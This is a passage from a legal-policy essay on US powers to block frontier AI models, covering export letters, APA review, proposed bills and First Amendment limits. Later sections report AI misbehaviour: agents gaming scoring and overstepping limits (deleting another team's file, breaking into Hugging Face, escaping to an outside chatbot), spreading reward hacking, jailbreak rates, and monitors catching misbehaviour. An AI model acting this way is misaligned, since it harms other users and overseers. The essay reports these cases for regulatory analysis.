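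The letter, which Bloomberg published four days later, explained little. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. It did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible, or explain why a rule about those countries justified restricting people from every other country. It also cited a power to impose "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security.

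An AI regulator that refused a model in these terms would probably lose a challenge under the APA. The letter resembled the Comptroller's first refusal of the Hartsville bank, except that the Comptroller had named the factors he was considering. A reader could not tell from the letter whether the safeguard bypass gave foreign users something unavailable from competing models, or what Anthropic would have to fix. Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, and suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

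Commerce partly eased the restriction, then lifted it on June 30, subject to conditions. An official testified that the order had not required interagency review. If so, one department could take a leading model off the world market without having to defend its reasoning to anyone else in government. Such review matters more when an order is unpublished, because outsiders cannot point out its mistakes.

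### Is using a model an export?

Even if Commerce had explained itself fully, it might have lacked the authority to act. Its rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count as a release. Letting them use the model may not, because a user sends questions over the internet and gets answers back without ever seeing the weights.

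The Harvard Law Review essay finds it "a considerable stretch" to call this a release. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on a very large number of its answers, a method called distillation. But the rules on releases to foreign nationals exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code. If that possibility does not make finished software a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should turn ordinary use of a model into one.

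Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised a different theory, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as a weapon component. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it does not fit the letter, which restricted the two models as a whole and mentioned no particular kind of answer. A regulator that relied on this theory would have to identify the dangerous answers, which would bring it much closer to giving reasons.

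On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington, D.C. It argued that using a model over the internet is not a release under the statute or the regulations. It also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Commerce lifted the restriction a week later, so the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Courts make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur and end too quickly to be litigated, but the company would have to show that it could reasonably expect to face such an order again.

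### Why the APA does not apply

A company cannot normally challenge an export order as arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the APA, including the sections on public comment and judicial review. Commerce therefore did not have to take comments, compile a record for a court or show a rational connection between its evidence and its order. Congress has long given export controls this kind of exemption because officials may need to act quickly on secret intelligence. That justification is easier to accept when an order stops a shipment of machine parts to one foreign buyer than when a product is withdrawn from everyone, including Americans.

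One of the two kinds of claim that survive is that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or entirely beyond its powers. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit considered such a claim from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court required the company to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it could not. In *NRC v. Texas*, the nuclear waste case, the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

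This standard would greatly affect the argument about releases. In an ordinary APA case after *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what "release" means and rule against Commerce if its reading was not the best one, whereas in an *ultra vires* case Commerce could win with an inferior reading as long as the statute did not plainly rule it out. A challenger might reply that restricting something other than an export is not a function under the Act, so the exemption does not apply. Courts would probably resist this argument, because it would restore full review whenever someone alleged that Commerce had misread the statute.

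Anthropic could also have brought constitutional claims, because courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress has been very clear. It could have claimed that the letter was retaliation for its speech, as it did against the Pentagon, or that it had a right to notice and a hearing. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated the rights of Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the President had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site. Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, although the statute barred review of the President's decision itself. Anthropic would first have had to show that it had a protected interest in offering its models to foreign users. Ralls had owned its wind farms, but courts have been reluctant to recognise a right to trade abroad.

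Under the exemption, a developer subject to an export order may be able to use emails and testimony to prove that officials acted from a bad motive, but it cannot challenge an honest decision as careless. This is odd, because careless decisions are surely the more common problem.

The time needed to get a court order would have been an obstacle too. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in California 17 days after it sued, which is fast for a case of that size. The export restriction lasted 18 days. Even with full APA rights, a developer that sued on the first day might have obtained an order only as the government was lifting the restriction. For a short emergency stop, a requirement to give specific reasons on the first day would help a developer more than a right to review months later, because the developer would at least know what to fix.

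### Voluntary tests with classified standards

Ten days before the Commerce letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary federal testing of frontier models. The order is public, but its cyber benchmarks are classified. Outside researchers and developers without cleared staff cannot check whether a benchmark resembles real attacks or whether the evaluators scored a model correctly.

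The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published set of hacking exercises could leak into a model's training data, and it could show attackers which weaknesses worry the government. But the government could keep the individual exercises secret and still publish what they measure, how it scores them and what score causes concern. Drug regulators publish what counts as a well-controlled trial without publishing companies' confidential data.

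A developer probably could not challenge a test result in court, because the result is not legally binding. But a developer deciding whether to take part in testing knows that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by private letter.

If Commerce relied on a poor score in such a letter, the developer would face a secret standard and almost no review of the reasons. If the Department of War relied on it in a designation under section 3252, the APA would apply, but the evidence might still be secret. Courts can read classified evidence privately. In the Anthropic case the government could file its whole record on the public docket, but with a benchmark result, the judge might see the score and the exercises while the developer saw only a summary, so the people best able to spot a flawed test could not examine it.

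## Proposed powers to block AI models and their court review

Congress could replace private letters and secret standards with a statute that sets out when officials may stop a model and lets a court review their reasons. Members of both parties proposed such laws in 2026. None had passed by early December, and any still pending when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Most of the other proposals would make developers hand over models for testing, or let officials stop a model they considered dangerous.

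### Who would decide, and when

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill in September 2025 that would make testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers could not market the most powerful models under the bill until they had submitted them to the Department of Energy. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a programme to generate "data-driven options for managing emerging risks". That suggests developers would have to have their models tested, but the models would not necessarily have to pass.

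Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed two bills in 2026. The July bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for releasing a model without first giving its weights to the National Security Agency, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The September bill would create an AI Safety Board with earlier access.

On July 23 two bipartisan groups in the House introduced bills to stop models in an emergency. One, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The other, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is sponsored by Jay Obernolte and has five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

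| Bill | Who acts | What triggers action | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Department of Energy | The model crosses a computing threshold | Before release |
| Warner, July | National Security Agency | The model could perform well at dangerous tasks | At least 21 days before release |
| Warner, September | AI Safety Board | A planned release | 45 days before release |
| Lieu–Moran | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | During the emergency |
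| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A 45-day order, then renewable 90-day orders |

Other proposals are less settled. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws in return. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions. The outline of a SAFE AI Act includes emergency stop powers. The American AI Security Act would add mandatory requirements to the currently voluntary federal scheme. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, dates the act to September 18.

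If a statute has no provision on court review, developers can normally use the APA's general right to sue. That would let them challenge a shutdown order, but probably not a poor result under a bill that only requires testing.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed clauses on evidence, reasons and court review. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer could release such a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use.

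The Secretary would have to find "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide help with a weapon that the public could not get elsewhere, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or evade control.

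A "present" risk could mean one that exists today even if the harm might be years away, and then "imminent" would add very little. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would decide what "present" means without deferring to the Secretary. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be near.

The Secretary must give "the factual basis for the finding and the principal reasons" in a written final order. The order must also identify what creates the danger, describe any correction that would remove it, and state when the Secretary will lift the restriction. The June export letter to Anthropic included almost none of this information.

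If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the risk, the finding must come with a technical assessment that uses them. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and without them the Secretary would not have to provide an assessment and a court would have less to compare the decision with. The Secretary must also consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would oversee safety assessments, but can overrule the Under Secretary. Requiring the Secretary to explain in writing any decision to do so would take little effort and would help a court.

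The Secretary can act faster through a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and a stated basis. Normally the developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait, but must explain why in writing.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The developer gets to see all the information the Secretary relied on. Then the Secretary can issue a 90-day final order, which can be renewed only on a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

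Under record-bound review, a court might uphold an order on old evidence even after the developer has repaired the model. This timetable solves that problem because the evidence goes out of date after 90 days at most, and the developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted. The Secretary must answer the application within 14 days.

However, under the bill, the final order need not be based on the same danger as the provisional one, although it must restrict much the same activity. The Secretary could suspend a model over cyber risk, hold a hearing on that risk, and then issue a final order based on the risk of biological weapons. *Chenery* would not prevent this, because the final order is a new decision with its own reasons. Congress should require another hearing if the reason changes.

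*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, makes a different criticism: the government would receive a lot of information but could "still only act on large events". Developers would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but officials could order a repair only if they found that a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan's November revision would allow corrective orders, which could fill this gap. An order to fix a safeguard should also be easier to justify than one to withdraw a whole model.

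### Forty-five days without a court

The bill sends court challenges to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., and appeals to the D.C. Circuit. The trial court must set a schedule within 10 days and may set aside a final order only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in ...". The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

Courts have much less power to review a provisional order. Until the Secretary issues a final order, "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" the provisional one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order expire without issuing a final one, no court will ever review its reasons. The June export restriction lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed a similar restriction under this bill without having to defend it in court.

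An exception covers claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. It does not clearly cover claims like Anthropic's free speech claim against the Pentagon, which accused officials of misusing their power to punish the company. A developer might still get a hearing, but it could spend most of the 45 days arguing about whether the court could hear the case.

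A court could check within a few days whether the Secretary has identified a danger the statute covers, using the statement the Secretary has to write anyway. The argument for keeping courts out at first is that a judge might allow the release of a dangerous model before the government has gathered its evidence. That is a reasonable objection to a full review, but it is less convincing as an objection to this quick check.

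Another clause would make the section the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed the section. The clause might have prevented the June letter, but only if Commerce had admitted that such a risk was its reason. The letter cited foreign military intelligence, which the government could argue was a separate ground. A developer would then have to prove that a catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

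Sending every case to Washington would at least avoid conflicting rulings like those on e-cigarettes. But developers could no longer choose where to sue. That choice mattered to Anthropic, which won in California under one statute and lost in the D.C. Circuit under another.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, would like a role for "independent judges" in AI safety. The phrase could mean courts or outside technical assessors.

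If he means that a court should decide whether to stop a model, the government would have to sue the developer, as it sued the mining company in *Reserve Mining*. The judge would hear new evidence and experts from both sides, and *Chenery* would not apply because there would be no agency decision to review. Developers would probably prefer this, but a trial can take months, so the government would need a way to get a temporary order within days. Technical assessors would be faster, but someone would still have to decide what to do with their findings.

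### What counts as enough evidence

Congress could tell courts to ask whether substantial evidence supports an order, instead of whether the order is arbitrary and capricious. In the foam insulation case, the Fifth Circuit thought this made a real difference. But in 1984 the D.C. Circuit held, in an opinion by then-Judge Antonin Scalia, that the two tests are the same when a court asks whether the facts support a decision. Because the FRONTIER Act sends every case to Washington, where that ruling applies, changing the standard would probably achieve less than its supporters hoped. Congress could achieve more by specifying what evidence is required, as it did for drugs in 1962.

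The burden of proof would matter more. At the department's hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The bill does not define "adequate", and the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. In court, the developer would have to show that the final order was unreasonable. Under the Senate's idea of a duty of care, a developer would have to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, so missing evidence would count against the developer instead of the government.

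There is a good argument for that, because the developer has the logs and weights and employs the people who trained the model. An official who has to prove danger from outside may know only what the developer chose to disclose. To address this, the FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to open their records to licensed independent assessors, who must report at least every six months. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Smaller developers would not have such an assessor, so the Secretary would start with weaker evidence about them.

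The computing threshold could leave other models out altogether. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less computing, but the bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Warner's July bill avoids this problem by covering any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). However, a developer may need to test a model thoroughly just to find out whether the law applies.

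### If the regulator doesn't answer

An approval law needs to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline for a decision. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell its drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects elsewhere, and in 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve each drug explicitly. Congress made a similar change for new industrial chemicals in 2016.

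Letting silence count as approval prevents a slow regulator from blocking a product, but it leaves a court with no reasons to review. In 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission split two to two over the results of a New England electricity auction, so the prices took effect automatically. The D.C. Circuit held that it could not review them because the Commission had not acted. In 2018 Congress made such deadlocks reviewable and required each commissioner to explain their views in writing. An AI law could similarly require the regulator's staff to publish their assessment if the deadline passed without a decision.

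If a regulator's failure to respond counts as a refusal, the developer bears the burden of delay, as e-cigarette makers did. The developer can sue over unreasonable delay, but courts usually give an overloaded agency considerable leeway.

Google's release pace shows how hard these deadlines could be to meet. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks. At that pace, if each review took 45 days, the regulator would have an average of nearly four Google models under review at any time (4/49 × 45). With Warner's 21 days, it would have about two. Other developers' models would add to the total.

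The reviews could overlap, so Google would not be limited to releasing one model every 45 days. Review would delay each model, but by less than 45 days if the regulator tested it while Google was still doing its own tests. The regulator could also review a family of similar models together, as long as it explained why results for one applied to the others. The chemical industry case over MDI shows what can go wrong without that explanation.

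A shorter deadline would not necessarily help developers. A regulator with only 10 days might refuse approval because it had not finished testing the model, and a court might well find that refusal reasonable if the developer had to prove safety. A better design would let the regulator approve limited release quickly and decide on general release later, with full reasons. The law should set a date for that second decision, or the temporary limits could become permanent.

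### Should the government vet models at all?

Analysts at the Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two free-market think tanks, object to any government vetting. The best argument for their view is that the harm from delay goes unseen. A regulator is blamed when an approved model helps an attacker, but not when a useful model arrives six months late. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused.

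Vetting can also protect large companies, which can afford the lawyers and tests, from smaller rivals. It gives officials bargaining power, because a developer waiting for approval has good reason not to criticise the government. No court will see the concessions a developer makes quietly.

But rejecting every approval bill would not remove the influence officials already have. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that on June 26, two weeks after the export restriction on Anthropic, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. There was no order to challenge, so OpenAI would have struggled to bring an APA case even if it had wanted to.

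The left-leaning think tank accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants disclosure and access to the courts whenever it does. It does not ask Congress for a general approval regime. Its strongest argument is that officials who can secretly decide who gets early access could give a new model to one party's campaign and not the other's before an election. Requiring officials to publish their reasons would make this much harder. Opponents of vetting should find that persuasive too, because a law that limits officials to orders courts can review could leave those officials with less power than they have now.

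It also suggests letting Congress override restrictions. Since *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, Congress has been able to do this only by passing a new law, which the President can veto. An override would therefore be a poor substitute for court review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others in a September letter to the Senate. They want the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and to require independent audits. They argue that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose, and they cite incidents that summer in which models escaped human oversight.

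The first *Chenery* opinion implies that a general rule can make individual decisions easier to defend. The letter does not mention court review, but developers could challenge the rule itself, and ossification would be a risk. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework, which has a similar aim, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set and update standards. It has no legislative text and leaves enforcement for later.

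The coalition also wants states to stay free to add stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress blocked state duties and a court then struck down the federal rules, developers might have neither to follow.

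Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, has more specific doubts. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that drug-style approval fits frontier models badly if Congress copies it unchanged. The product is hard to define, and nobody can confidently list the possible harms or estimate their odds. Risks can spread from one system to others, and the company that trains a model may not be the one that adapts or sells it.

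A regulator would face each of these problems when writing its reasons. It would have to specify which version it had approved, with which tools, and explain how far its tests applied to products that other companies built from it. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they suggest first learning from other kinds of regulation and from better tests. This favours starting with audits and emergency orders, although a law that waits for good tests would offer little protection if a dangerous model arrived before them.

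### Is a release licence a restraint on speech?

A developer might also argue that an approval regime violates the First Amendment. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

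The closest precedent involves export licences. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed a licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licence requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules and the court never decided it.

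Bernstein argued that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. That argument is weaker for model weights, since nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. The developer could instead argue that the model's answers are speech, because the developer shaped them through training and users have an interest in receiving them. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, and the question is still open.

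Even if releasing a model is speech, the government could argue that it is regulating what the model does. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a court's ban on publishing it because of what it could do. A rule about whether a model can break into a hospital network looks similar, unlike one about whether its political answers are balanced. A regulator that included a rule on political balance would make its whole regime easier to challenge.

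If courts did treat approval as censorship, they would probably start from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court ruled for him and set safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film, any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. In 2002 the Court held that a permit system that ignores content, such as one for large events in a park, does not need all of these safeguards but does need clear standards and court review.

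The *Freedman* safeguards would require the government to sue and persuade a judge with evidence, whereas in ordinary review under the APA, the developer sues and the judge defers to a reasonable decision. The FRONTIER Act would fail that test because a provisional order can last 45 days with no court able to review its basis. The Act might survive if judges treated it as a rule about dangerous functions rather than speech, and they might allow even a direct restraint on speech if the danger were grave enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, though the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

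The First Amendment might also help a developer when the APA cannot. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books had imposed an unlawful prior restraint by sending distributors notices about objectionable ones. A developer that delayed a model after a threatening call from an official could make the same argument. It would have to prove that the release was speech and that the official had coerced the delay, and companies that need the government's goodwill seldom want to bring such a case.

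## What developers would have to put in the record

An approval regime that survived these constitutional challenges would depend heavily on the developer's application, because a court would look at little beyond the evidence the regulator had. If the application contained little evidence, the regulator would have little with which to defend its approval. The list below is a projection from the cases on other products.

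| Item in the file | Question it would help a court answer |
|---|---|
| Identity and version of the model, and the planned release | What exactly did the regulator approve or refuse? |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Does the evidence support the finding about risk? |
| Tests of safeguards | Will the measures that make the risk acceptable work? |
| Tests of the model as an agent | Did the regulator consider how people will really use it? |
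| Security of the weights | Could the regulator reasonably assume that nobody will steal them? |
| Incident history | Does the explanation fit what has already happened? |
| Monitoring and withdrawal plans | What happens if the regulator's prediction is wrong? |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Did the regulator answer the evidence against its decision? |
| Alternatives such as staged release | Did it consider a less drastic option? |

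### Which model, and for whom?

A product name is not enough to identify a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products launched that June used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. When someone asked Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. An approval of "Fable 5" would therefore have covered two models and the filter that routed questions between them.

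The developer should identify the model's weights in the file by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if the weights change. It should also list the filters, standing instructions, tools and back-up models, and state who will get access and whether it will publish the weights. It should propose which later changes would need a new approval. Otherwise, it could replace the approved model with a different one under the same name.

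This part of the file is weak if the developer tested something different from what it plans to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports testing the model as an agent "without the additional safeguards we apply in production", and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. That is useful evidence of what could happen if the safeguards failed, but poor evidence about the product customers get. A regulator would also need results with the safeguards on.

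### How hard did the testers try?

If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, the result supports rejecting the application, but a failure supports approval only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. They might give it better tools, more computing time and many attempts, or use a version trained not to refuse. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that companies commonly say they intend to make this effort. But a company applying for approval benefits from a low score, so a regulator shouldn't assume that it did. The file should record the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. It should also show whether the score was still rising when the testers stopped, because if it was, they had not found the model's limit.

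The results must also be relevant to the statutory test. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

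The companies wrote both thresholds themselves. A regulator would have to explain how the thresholds relate to a statutory phrase such as "unreasonable risk", much as EPA had to connect its imaginary gas with MDI. Anthropic admitted "some uncertainty" about its conclusion and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. A regulator could reason the same way if it had evidence that the safeguards worked.

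### Safeguards under attack

Average results can make safeguards look better than they are. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, estimates the chance that a single attempt will get past a model's safeguards. For requests about biological weapons, the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.9%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 attempts. Attackers also differ in skill, so an average over everyone understates what the best can do. Of the 4,508 people counted in Gray Swan's competition figures, only 1,179 broke any model's safeguards.

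Someone who gets past a safeguard may still get no useful help, because the answer may be wrong or already public. Developers should record in the file how many attacks the testers made, how long the testers had, and what they obtained from the successful attacks.

Agents need separate tests because they can do damage while carrying out an innocent request. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if, for example, it tampered with the scoring or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%.

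Each figure is a mean across the 25 scenarios. A score of 0.8% could therefore mean that an agent never cheated in 24 of them and cheated 20% of the time in the other. If that scenario involved hospital records, its result might determine whether the application is approved, so the regulator should ask for the results of each scenario.

Tests of single agents may also be a poor guide to how teams behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The rates might be quite different on other tasks. But if a developer plans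 to let customers run teams of agents, a regulator that looks only at single agents will miss the important risk that cheating can spread from one agent to another.

### Stolen weights and past incidents

RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders from stealing the weights. That assessment is two years old, so an application would need a current one. An application that only named a security standard would be weak. It would be much stronger if it included the results of a serious attempt to steal the weights.

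The incident history should include failures during development, even if they harmed nobody. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. If OpenAI applied for approval and the regulator accepted its containment as reliable without discussing that incident, the regulator's explanation would contradict the evidence.

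Exact times make an incident report more useful. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. It has since built a control that cuts off research models within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the delay came after a person had started checking, so a developer's response plan should also name who can give the order and set a time limit for the decision.

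OpenAI tested another monitoring system by rerunning a small set of tasks in which a model had misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low-severity. The test is sensible, but it covers only kinds of misbehaviour the company already knew about.

A withdrawal plan could also help the regulator defend an immediate suspension under the APA, if the approval listed the events that would trigger one, such as a confirmed theft of the weights. The Act normally requires an agency to give a licence holder notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to withdraw the licence, but it makes exceptions for wilful violations and for cases where public health or safety requires faster action.

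### Outside reports and staged release

In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Protocols like these belong in the record, because a court may want to know whether the developer could delay or remove a finding. The record should also contain the evaluators' full reports, since a developer's summary could easily leave out the one evaluator who disagreed.

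A regulator that relied on part of an evaluator's report might have to disclose the rest. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the FCC had relied on staff studies of whether internet service over power lines would interfere with radio, but published them with passages blacked out. The D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to release those passages for public comment, because the agency could not disclose only selected parts of studies it relied on. That case concerned a rule, and courts require less disclosure when an agency decides a single application informally. Quoting only the favourable parts of a report would still be risky in both kinds of decision.

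Disagreement inside the company is also relevant to the record. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. If they did, the regulator would want to see the recommendation. But employees may write less frankly if they expect officials and judges to read their work. A reasonable compromise would be to require the group's final recommendation but not its drafts and messages.

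Staged release is a realistic alternative because developers already use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations can apply for the version with fewer restrictions. A regulator that refused such a model outright without considering release to vetted users would repeat NHTSA's mistake with airbags. The application should estimate the remaining risk and the loss to users under each option. If it covers only full release or none, the regulator will have little basis for assessing anything in between.

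### What developers already write

A system card is a report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that a developer normally publishes at launch. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers much of the list, including outside testing by METR. It also reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

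A system card has gaps as a legal record, though. The developer chooses the tests and mostly reports scores, but a court may need the logs to check a disputed finding. The estimate of misalignment risk also depends on a separate risk report, so a regulator relying on the card would need both documents. Cards can change after publication, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log. A regulator should therefore keep the version it read, because a later edit cannot support an earlier decision.

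The model report under the EU's Code of Practice comes closer, since developers write it for a regulator. They must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion, and include any outside evaluators' reports. They must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets these duties and California's.

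The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the report is normally due only when the model goes on the market. The Commission does not have to accept or reject it. A US regulator could treat such a report as the developer's argument, but would still have to apply the statute's test and write its own reasons.

A safety case supplies more of the reasoning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI developers. A safety case links each piece of evidence to a claim, so if a test turns out to be flawed, a judge can see which conclusions depended on it.

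Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already has much of this structure. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report also has a section on limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

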